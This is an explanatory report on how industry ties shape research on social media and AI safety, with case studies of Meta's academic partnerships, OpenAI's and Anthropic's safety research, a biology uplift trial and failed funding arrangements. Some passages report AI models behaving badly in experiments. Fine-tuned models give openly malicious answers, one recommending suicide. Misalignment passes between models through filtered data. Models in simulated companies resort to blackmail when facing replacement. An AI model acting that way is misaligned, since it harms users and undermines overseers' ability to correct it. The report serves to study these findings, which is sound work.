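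They would also need to know who had ties. If AI safety papers were like the social media ones, a study that relied on published disclosures would treat 80 of every 100 papers as independent, although 29 of those 80 had ties. Suppose that 70% of papers with ties and 50% of truly independent papers reached conclusions that suited companies. The figure for the apparently independent papers would then be 57%, and the measured gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 13. Undisclosed ties can therefore make company funding look less harmful than it is.

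The tobacco study suggests starting with reviews and position papers. Few sets of AI safety experiments are as uniform as drug trials, but many of these papers address the same questions, such as whether developers can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. Researchers could record each author's industry ties from CVs and have people who don't know the authors' names classify the conclusions. This would compare authors who had much the same evidence, though it wouldn't account for differences in skill and prior belief.

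## Facebook, Meta and outside academics: the best-documented partnership

Facebook's two large partnerships with academics show how ties between companies and researchers work from day to day. The company, which has called itself Meta since 2021, owned the system under study, held the records of what people did on it and decided who could see them. Academics who want to study a closed AI model are in a similar position, but no AI safety partnership seems to have left such a detailed public record. In the second Facebook project, an outside observer spent more than 500 hours watching the two sides work.

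### Social Science One

The first project began in 2018, days after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, describe the problem they wanted to solve: independent academics, who can publish what they like, can't get the data, while a company's employees and consultants can see all of it but need permission to publish.

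Their solution, Social Science One, split the work between two groups of academics. Senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever company information they needed and give up the right to publish from it. They would then choose outside researchers, who would receive limited data and publish without the company's approval. If Facebook broke its promises, the senior scholars had to tell the public. Eight foundations with very different politics pooled money to pay for the research. Facebook agreed on the general topic and helped appoint the first co-chairs, King and Persily, but it had no say over which researchers got data.

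None of this could make Facebook deliver the data. King and Persily had expected it to take two months, but it took twenty, according to *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*. Before then, they and the project's European advisers had used their right to complain, writing in Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

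Facebook had some reason for caution, since it had just paid a $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica. It sometimes argued that privacy rules prevented researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed but accepted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures so that nobody can identify any one person. The dataset Facebook finally released in 2020 summarised how people had responded to 38 million links.

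In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had spotted the problem, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). By then, researchers had been using the data for two years in many studies, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

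The missing users were those with no detectable political leaning, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they were the users whose politics were known. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran an analysis they had published only weeks before Facebook's announcement. With the missing users restored, fake news fell from 10% of clicks to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate deception unlikely. But even with complete freedom to publish and no company money, the outside researchers couldn't check whether the data were right.

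### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 presidential election, Facebook tried a closer arrangement. Academics would design experiments on Facebook and Instagram, and the company's researchers would help run them and handle the data. The two sides planned 17 papers.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, two professors with existing ties to the company, led the academic side. They chose the rest of their team only from people who had already worked with Social Science One, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Facebook paid for the research, but the academics took no money. They also turned down temporary employment, which would have let them see the raw data. Instead, they checked the code and watched over a shared screen while company researchers ran it.

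The academics had the final say on the analysis and text of each paper. The company could object on privacy or legal grounds, but it couldn't block a result it disliked. Both sides registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so outsiders could check that they "didn't hide any of the results", as Facebook (2020) put it.

One of the experiments tested what happened when people left the platforms. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, report that Facebook invited 10.6 million of its users. The final sample included 19,857 of them and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for one week. If everyone had complied, the payments would have totaled about $2.1 million, before any fees for answering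 surveys.

The table gives some of the effects of leaving Facebook, mostly in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. For comparison, college graduates knew about 0.54 SD more about recent news than other people did.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Net votes for Trump | −0.026 units | 0.015 | 0.076 |
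| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.031 SD | 0.049 | 0.189 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD | 0.069 | 0.190 |

People who left Facebook took less part in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They knew less about recent news but may have been slightly better at recognising false stories. Leaving had little or no effect on whether they voted.

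The experiment can't show what years of using Facebook do to someone, or what would happen if everybody left at once. Only people who were willing to leave for the money took part.

### When is a result significant?

The Trump result caused an argument about statistics. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, the same change as if 1.3% of participants had switched from Trump to Biden, or 2.6% had stayed home instead of voting for Trump. If leaving had no effect, a result at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Many researchers call a result significant if that probability is below 5%.

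But Allcott and colleagues tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 56% (1 − 0.95^16). They therefore used a correction that converts each p-value into a q-value. In its simplest form, the correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and divides it by the result's rank, counting from the smallest p-value. The Trump result appears to rank third of 16, which gives 0.015 × 16 / 3 = 0.08. They used a refined version and got 0.076, above their limit of 0.05.

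Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's researchers have applied looser standards to findings that reflect well on the company. One of Meta's studies of well-being counted results with p below 0.1 as significant, and its papers on how Facebook increased voter turnout used the usual threshold of 0.05. The Trump result would have been significant by either standard.

This criticism is fair for Meta's research as a whole but weaker for this experiment. The academics had registered the stricter limit on 22 September 2020, before they had any data, and a study with 16 main results needs some correction. They also published both numbers and did not mistake "not significant" for "no effect", writing in their summary that leaving Facebook "may have reduced" votes for Trump.

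### "Independence by permission"

Meta said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). The political scientist Kevin Munger pointed out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the word "independent" appears 18 times in Meta's press release.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had watched the project since June 2020 as its official observer. He attended 350 online meetings, did 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but was not a model for future partnerships, because it had "independence by permission from Meta". Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his evidence in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

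Several academics wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation. Meta refused, so the team could switch off or replace existing features but couldn't find out whether a better design was possible.

Access to data was another problem. For one paper, the academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they hadn't had network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. This may have been a misunderstanding. But former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more, so outsiders could miss data they didn't know to ask for.

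Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments with users' feeds to have the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. There was an innocent reason for this order too, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, a later paper from the project, was less flattering and found that networks of deceptive accounts had reached at least 37 million American Facebook users.

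Some of the protections worked. When the two sides disagreed about methods, the academics decided. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. Meta also wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. But Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought Clegg's statement went further than the evidence.

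Because the academics refused Meta's money, they needed their own institutions' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner doubted that researchers in many other countries could afford to do the same.

### The 63 emergency measures

The most serious dispute is about one of the first four papers. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, the team gave some Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with the feed produced by Facebook's usual algorithm. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithm's feed than of the newest-first feed. Switching to the newest-first feed hardly changed users' attitudes.

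During those three months, however, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about the election, so the algorithm was not operating as usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for the effect of these measures in the dataset that Social Science One had helped create. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% from election day. The researchers argued that much of the algorithm's apparent advantage might have come from the temporary measures.

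A rough calculation suggests how much the measures could have affected the result. If the level of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed is set at 100, the study found a level of 59 in the algorithm's feed. About 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day. If the measures cut the algorithm's level by 24% on those days and didn't affect the other feed, its normal level would be about 68. The algorithm's feed would still contain less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but the gap would be 32% rather than the reported 41%. The real figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the drop.

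The public has never seen the full list of measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One pushed posts down the feed if they contained keywords linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta ended it on 30 November, then revived it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. So at least some of the measures applied for only part of the experiment.

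The researchers stood by their results and noted that they had always warned against simple conclusions. *Science* published an editorial saying that the measures may have affected the findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The dispute has little bearing on the experiment in which people left Facebook, because that experiment ended as the election took place.

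Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta had an urgent reason to act that had nothing to do with the study. But it does illustrate a weakness in preregistration, which committed the academics to a plan while leaving Meta free to change what they were measuring.

Researchers have also argued over who controlled the measurements. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), both members of the project, rejected another group's claim that the academics had let industry control how they coded their variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that other researchers can't replicate findings that rely on a platform's own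 classifiers, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

Both sides may be right, as one of the project's newest papers illustrates. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that most people saw little content from untrustworthy sources (1.1% for the median Facebook user). But a source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, as UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out. The academics could choose how to use this label, but they had no control over which posts the fact-checkers missed. Nobody can repeat the study in the United States now, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025.

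### Working without permission

Some academics study social media without asking the company. At New York University, the Ad Observatory recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. The researchers could choose their own questions and check their own data, but they still needed Facebook accounts. Facebook demanded that they stop and, as the Daily Dot reported, closed their accounts in August 2021. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the project, but this seems to be a mistake.

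Academics can now also run some experiments without a platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, discusses one that changed the order of posts in people's feeds and found an effect on hostility between political parties. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the 2020 project, was one of the two researchers who wrote about the experiment in *Science*. Such experiments don't need the company's permission, but they can't use its internal records or cover hundreds of millions of accounts.

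### Teenagers' data and European law

Meta's next partnership gave academics more limited data. As of October 2025, Meta was working with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, to give four selected laboratories data on teenage users. The laboratories could not ask for the specific content the teenagers had seen or shared, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Yet Meta's own staff had found that content mattered. In one internal study, 10.5% of the content seen by teenagers with body image problems was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

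The partnership uses registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it whatever the result. This stops anyone from suppressing an unwelcome finding later, but a company could still look at its own data first and offer academics only the questions with harmless answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim that Meta has done it.

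The European Union has tried to take decisions about data access away from companies. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to the public. A national regulator decides who qualifies, but a company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The law doesn't guarantee that the data will be complete, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that late or faulty data, as in Social Science One, could be a recurring problem.

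### The five parts of independence

| | Social Science One | 2020 election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Academics, within a topic agreed with Facebook | Academics, but Meta could refuse an experiment |
| Who chose the method? | Academics, using summarised and noisy data | Academics, using existing features and often Meta's labels |
| Who controlled access? | Academics chose the researchers, Facebook supplied the data | Meta |
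| Who decided on publication? | Academics | Academics, subject to privacy and legal checks |
| Who paid? | Eight foundations | Meta, though the academics took nothing |

Social Science One was formally more independent than the 2020 team, but its researchers waited almost two years for data that turned out to be wrong. The 2020 team gave up some independence and could run experiments that no university could have run alone. Its strongest protection covered publication, which is also what universities and AI assessors tend to negotiate hardest for. Meta influenced the work mostly by controlling access, and this affected which experiments were possible and what the academics knew to ask for.

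AI safety researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves, as they can't with Facebook. A company can also save a copy of a closed model and let outsiders test exactly the same version again. The Facebook research can't be repeated under the same conditions because it took place during the 2020 election. An agreement could require the company to keep the saved copy unchanged and report any new safeguards, which would prevent a repeat of the dispute over the 63 measures.

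Privacy is also less of an obstacle in tests of a model's behaviour, because they rarely need personal data. Studies of how chatbots affect their users are much closer to the Facebook case. To find out whether people become dependent on a chatbot, researchers may need private conversations that only the company holds, and may have to rely on the company's software to classify them.

Delays matter more in AI research than in social media research, because companies replace their AI models often. The first four election papers took three years to appear, but Facebook was still much the same product when they did.

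## Partnerships on AI safety that worked, failed or were refused

An official observer watched the Meta election studies, so outsiders can see where the company's influence lay. Partnerships on AI safety have left thinner records, mostly papers, programme pages and press reports. These are enough to put four tests to each case:

- Completion: did the researchers finish the work?
- Publication: could findings unwelcome to the company appear?
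- Checking: could other people test the findings?
- Change: did a developer or a government do anything differently as a result?

It is hard to judge whether a company lets its university partners publish freely, because a reassuring result doesn't show what the company would have done with an alarming one. It is also hard to judge whether the research changed the company's practices, because developers rarely explain why they altered a training method.

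### A discovery outside OpenAI and an explanation inside it

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues, none of them at OpenAI, fine-tuned the company's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and some of its answers were openly malicious. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

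Evans directs a research group called Truthful AI. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with him, he thinks the model, having learned to sabotage code, is most likely playing the role of the kind of person who would do that.

OpenAI sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers, so this sort of experiment didn't require a research contract or any GPUs. But customers couldn't examine the model's internal activity to find out whether Evans was right.

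OpenAI's own researchers could examine the model's internals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first repeated the result, then extended it to other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained separate copies of the model on each set. Wrong answers in any subject made the model misaligned, and correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

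To find the cause, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million patterns. They worked in four steps:

1. They measured how active each pattern was on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. They kept the 1,000 patterns whose activity had risen most.
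3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which ones produced malicious answers, and weakened them in the misaligned copies to see which ones stopped them.
4. They looked up the kinds of text that normally activate the ten most powerful patterns.

The most powerful one usually responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. This supports Evans's explanation. The model probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

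The damage was easy to undo. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, and training on correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues put the 35 steps at 120 examples, although at four examples per step the total would be 140. They also found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while ordinary tests still detected no misalignment, so its activity might serve as an early warning.

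The researchers finished both pieces of work and made them public. OpenAI also explained the result to general readers in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). A company might not mind publishing a fault that it can fix with about a hundred examples. But Wang and colleagues also disclosed a result that is harder to present as good news, in which an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem.

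Other researchers have checked much of this on open-weight models. One team found misaligned answers 40% of the time in a model with 14 billion parameters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn tested OpenAI's explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening single patterns, and they could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

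Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the internal part of the study on GPT-4o itself, but the Bonn study shows that a university can now do this kind of work if it has a suitable open model. In 2025, it was natural for outsiders to find the effect and for the company to explain it. That division may have depended more on who had the right tools at the time than on any lasting advantage.

Evidence of change is weaker, and none of it shows that OpenAI now trains its models differently. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check their data carefully near the end of training, and propose monitoring patterns such as the toxic persona. OpenAI has continued the research. Its paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad data also weakens some patterns that keep the model well behaved, and the Bonn group found something similar.

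Developers may also have less to fix than the experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real human mistakes instead of wrong answers written by a model, and found misalignment in less than 1% of answers after excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent.

The two teams had no formal partnership. Each team chose its own question, and neither needed the other's permission to publish. They cooperated mainly by reading each other's work, and Wang and colleagues thank Evans for his comments on their paper.

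### Anthropic's fellows and the numbers that carried a preference

The Anthropic Fellows Program is much closer to a partnership in the usual sense. Anthropic began it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have now taken part. Applicants don't need a doctorate or published papers.

Anthropic offered fellows in the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. At the $1.86 per GPU-hour used earlier, $15,000 would keep 11 A100 GPUs running all month, while a typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs for days at a time. The stipend and computing together cost roughly $125,000 per fellow.

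Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so they generally don't get the kind of access to the company's systems that METR has. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and the fellows choose from these and develop them with their mentors. The work has to fit the company's research priorities and is meant to produce a public result, such as a paper.

One of the best-known results is *subliminal learning*, from a 2025 study led by two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le. They studied whether one AI model could pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. This matters because developers often train models on text written by other models.

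The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers and removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining replies. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls.

The researchers also trained student models on numbers from a misaligned teacher model. Scientific American reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers. According to Anthropic, the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A developer that trains a model on the output of its own earlier models might therefore pass on a fault that filtering would not catch.

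*Nature* later published the study, and university researchers have examined it closely. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues at Stanford, Northeastern, the Technion and Columbia, suggests that a model's internal representations of "owl" and of certain numbers are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

The most demanding check came from the University of Chicago. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the addition. Training a student model on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 21% at rank 8, and to 50% at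 rank 32. At rank 512 the share was only 10%, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

The result also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. The rank-32 figure was 50% when the student had the same instructions in training and testing, but fell to 13% when it had none in the test. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. But they got it to work for several animals, including eagles and wolves, that the original team had tried without success on the same open model.

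A group with no stake in the result could repeat the experiment, which is what the checking test is for. The group found both more cases and narrower limits. But the original team got its most consistent results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine those models in the same way, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The work on subliminal learning is a weak test of whether fellows can publish bad news about Anthropic, because the problem affects every developer and the clearest examples involved a competitor's models. Another fellows' project tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where models from different developers sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic publicises this result even though it reflects badly on the industry, but it is different from a finding that only Anthropic's model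 has a serious fault.

An early Anthropic fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says this became a key part of the safeguards for its more dangerous models, but nobody outside the company has confirmed how much difference it made.

### Whether a fellow is an outsider

News reports describe the fellows differently. Science in Poland describes Cloud and Le as "from Anthropic", while Scientific American calls Cloud an "Anthropic research fellow". The project's mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, and another co-author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, works at the Warsaw University of Technology. Someone counting papers could reasonably classify the study as company work, joint work or outside research.

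The fellows' independence varies across the five parts. Anthropic pays them, and its staff propose the questions. Fellows choose their methods with their mentors. They have more independence in access, since anyone can use an open model or buy an API account, and Anthropic couldn't easily stop them continuing a project after they left. The programme's public terms include a promise to aim for publication but don't specify who settles a disagreement about what a paper should say.

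Fellows may also hope for a job at Anthropic, which over 35% of past fellows have joined full-time. This is good for the company and probably for many of the fellows, but a fellow who wants to be hired has a reason to avoid annoying a mentor. In studies that compare company-funded with independent research, it would be safest to count fellows as company-funded, even when they use no company systems.

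### A biology trial with company backing

Developers worry that AI models could help someone with no training make a biological weapon. Models do well on written biology tests, but someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested in practice how much AI models help novices in biology, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR.

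The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for four hours each weekday and used harmless materials to try to learn a series of tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

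The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when they chose the size of the trial, and with forecasts from a panel of experts and skilled forecasters.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by the panel | 27.0% | 12.0% |
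| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

So few people succeeded that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the very large benefit the researchers had planned for than against a moderate one.

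Other results were less reassuring. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

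Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some had trouble getting correct answers from the models, and those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. More practised users or newer models might produce a different result. The trial used models from summer 2025, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

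The money for the trial came from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Staff from these four companies and from Meta and Amazon helped design or run the trial. The models had their safety classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers can't arrange. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

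Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board that assessed whether publishing the paper would be dangerous and then authorised it. One board member was Chris Meserole, whose appointment to run the Forum appears in its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The board could apparently have stopped the paper, but it's unclear whether it decided by majority or whether one member could have blocked publication.

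There is a good reason for a board like this, because a detailed account of how novices learned to make a virus could help people who want to cause harm. But a board without funders could have made the same judgement about which methods to keep secret, and readers would not have to wonder whether the funders in two of its seats were protecting their interest in the result. This matters less here because the main finding suited the companies, but the arrangement would have faced a real test if the AI group had done five times better.

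Several other safeguards made the result hard to adjust. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned the groups. A commercial ethics board approved the study, which addresses a concern among academics interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* that research outside universities often has no formal ethics review.

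Anyone can download the analysis code, so the calculations are easy to check. Repeating the trial would require another laboratory and another 150 people for eight weeks, and by then the models would have changed again. The trial therefore passes the completion test and part of the checking test. Governments and companies had mostly relied on written tests and guesses, and now they have a measured figure. Showing that any company changed its safeguards because of the trial would require separate evidence.

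### Superalignment: a team that closed within a year

A partnership can also fail because the company's people leave. In mid-2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans, and promised it 20% of the company's compute over four years. In December 2023, the company offered $10 million in grants for outside research on the same problem.

The team lasted less than a year. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led it with Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then closed the team, which still had about 25 people, and had never given it the promised compute. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI later also closed its AGI Readiness team.

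What happened to the grants is much harder to trace than what happened to the team. A university that had already received its money could keep working, and the team's closure didn't stop anyone from publishing. But a grantee would have lost a group inside OpenAI that understood the project, could help arrange access to models and had a reason to act on the results. The closure therefore made it less likely that OpenAI would use the research, more than it threatened the research itself, so a list of papers from the grants would not be enough to tell whether the closure did any harm.

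A doctorate may take four or five years, and this team existed for about ten months. A university could ask for the whole grant at the start, or for a named replacement if its contact at the company leaves, but neither would guarantee that the new contact would care about the work. OpenAI's later contribution to the Alignment Project carries less of this risk because a government institute runs that fund.

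Leike moved to Anthropic, which lists him among the potential mentors for its fellows, so outside researchers may still benefit from his expertise. That probably did little to reassure students whom OpenAI was funding in 2024.

### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

At the AI Safety Fund, by contrast, the companies stayed and the independent administrator left. The fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Its donors were the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, along with the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

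The donors chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund, which the Forum described as "administered independently". But the separation was incomplete, because Meridian took advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies as well as independent experts and experienced grantmakers. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, had kept Amazon out of its reviews.

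In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to its page on the *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum is an association of AI companies, and the fund's purposes include paying for independent tests of those companies' models.

Nothing suggests that the companies forced this change, and the fund completed two rounds of grants. It chose the second round from over 100 proposals, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls the review rigorous. Researchers who already had grants may not have noticed much difference, but anyone who now wanted money to test OpenAI's models would be applying to an organisation that OpenAI helped to found.

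The donors could have looked for another outside administrator, but finding one takes time and may not have seemed worth the effort for a small fund that had already made two rounds of grants. The case shows why a fund needs to decide in advance who will replace its independent administrator, which can protect researchers only while it exists.

### Researchers who refused Google's money

Researchers sometimes turn down a company even when the terms are generous. In November 2020, Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario who studies the social effects of AI, applied for a Google award of up to $60,000 with no conditions attached. He applied because he thought Google was building one of the industry's best AI ethics teams.

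A few weeks later, Timnit Gebru, who co-led that team, no longer worked at Google. Her managers had objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned its commitment to diversity in an email to colleagues. Google said that she had set conditions for staying, that it had accepted her resignation, and that the paper fell below its standard for publication. Gebru gave a longer account of her time there to MIT Technology Review (2020).

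Within days, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). In February 2021, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had publicly supported Gebru. The company said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Times Higher Education.

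In March, Google offered Stark an unconditional award, and he refused it, according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Such an award is about as safe as company money gets by the usual standards of a funding agreement, but he objected to how Google had treated people doing work similar to his.

Organisers of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, made a similar decision a little over a week after Mitchell's dismissal, suspending Google's sponsorship for 2021. Michael Ekstrand, one of those responsible for sponsorship, told VentureBeat that the executive committee had concluded that Google's sponsorship that year wouldn't serve the conference's interests.

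A refusal produces no research, so completion and checking don't apply, but publication does because the dispute began with a paper. Gebru was an employee, so Google had much more power over her work than a company normally has over the work of a professor it funds. But academics had treated her team as evidence that Google would tolerate criticism, and they learned something from its loss about how the company might treat a critical partner.

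Google reviewed Gebru's departure, reportedly changed its policies on diversity hiring and research publication, and put the ethics team under a new head, Marian Croak, in a reorganisation of about 100 engineers. But Google was also under pressure from its own staff, the press and the open letter, so it's impossible to tell how much the refused $60,000 award or the one lost sponsorship contributed to these changes.

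Refusing money can also have the perverse effect of reducing the share of critics among the researchers a company funds. Suppose Google offers awards to ten ethics researchers, five of them strong critics of the company, and three of the critics refuse. Two of the seven who accept are critics, so the critics' share falls from 50% to 29%. This is a kind of industrial selection in which critics remove themselves from the funded group. The effect may be larger if the company offers the three refused awards to other people.

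The argument for refusing company money is that companies value their reputation among researchers. Sponsoring a conference like FAccT brings a company goodwill and a chance to recruit, and a company that expects to lose both may be more hesitant to punish a critic. Refusing works best when many people do it together and say why. A researcher acting alone mostly gives up money that somebody else will take, and one without a secure job or another grant may not be able to afford to refuse.

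### Failures that nobody announces

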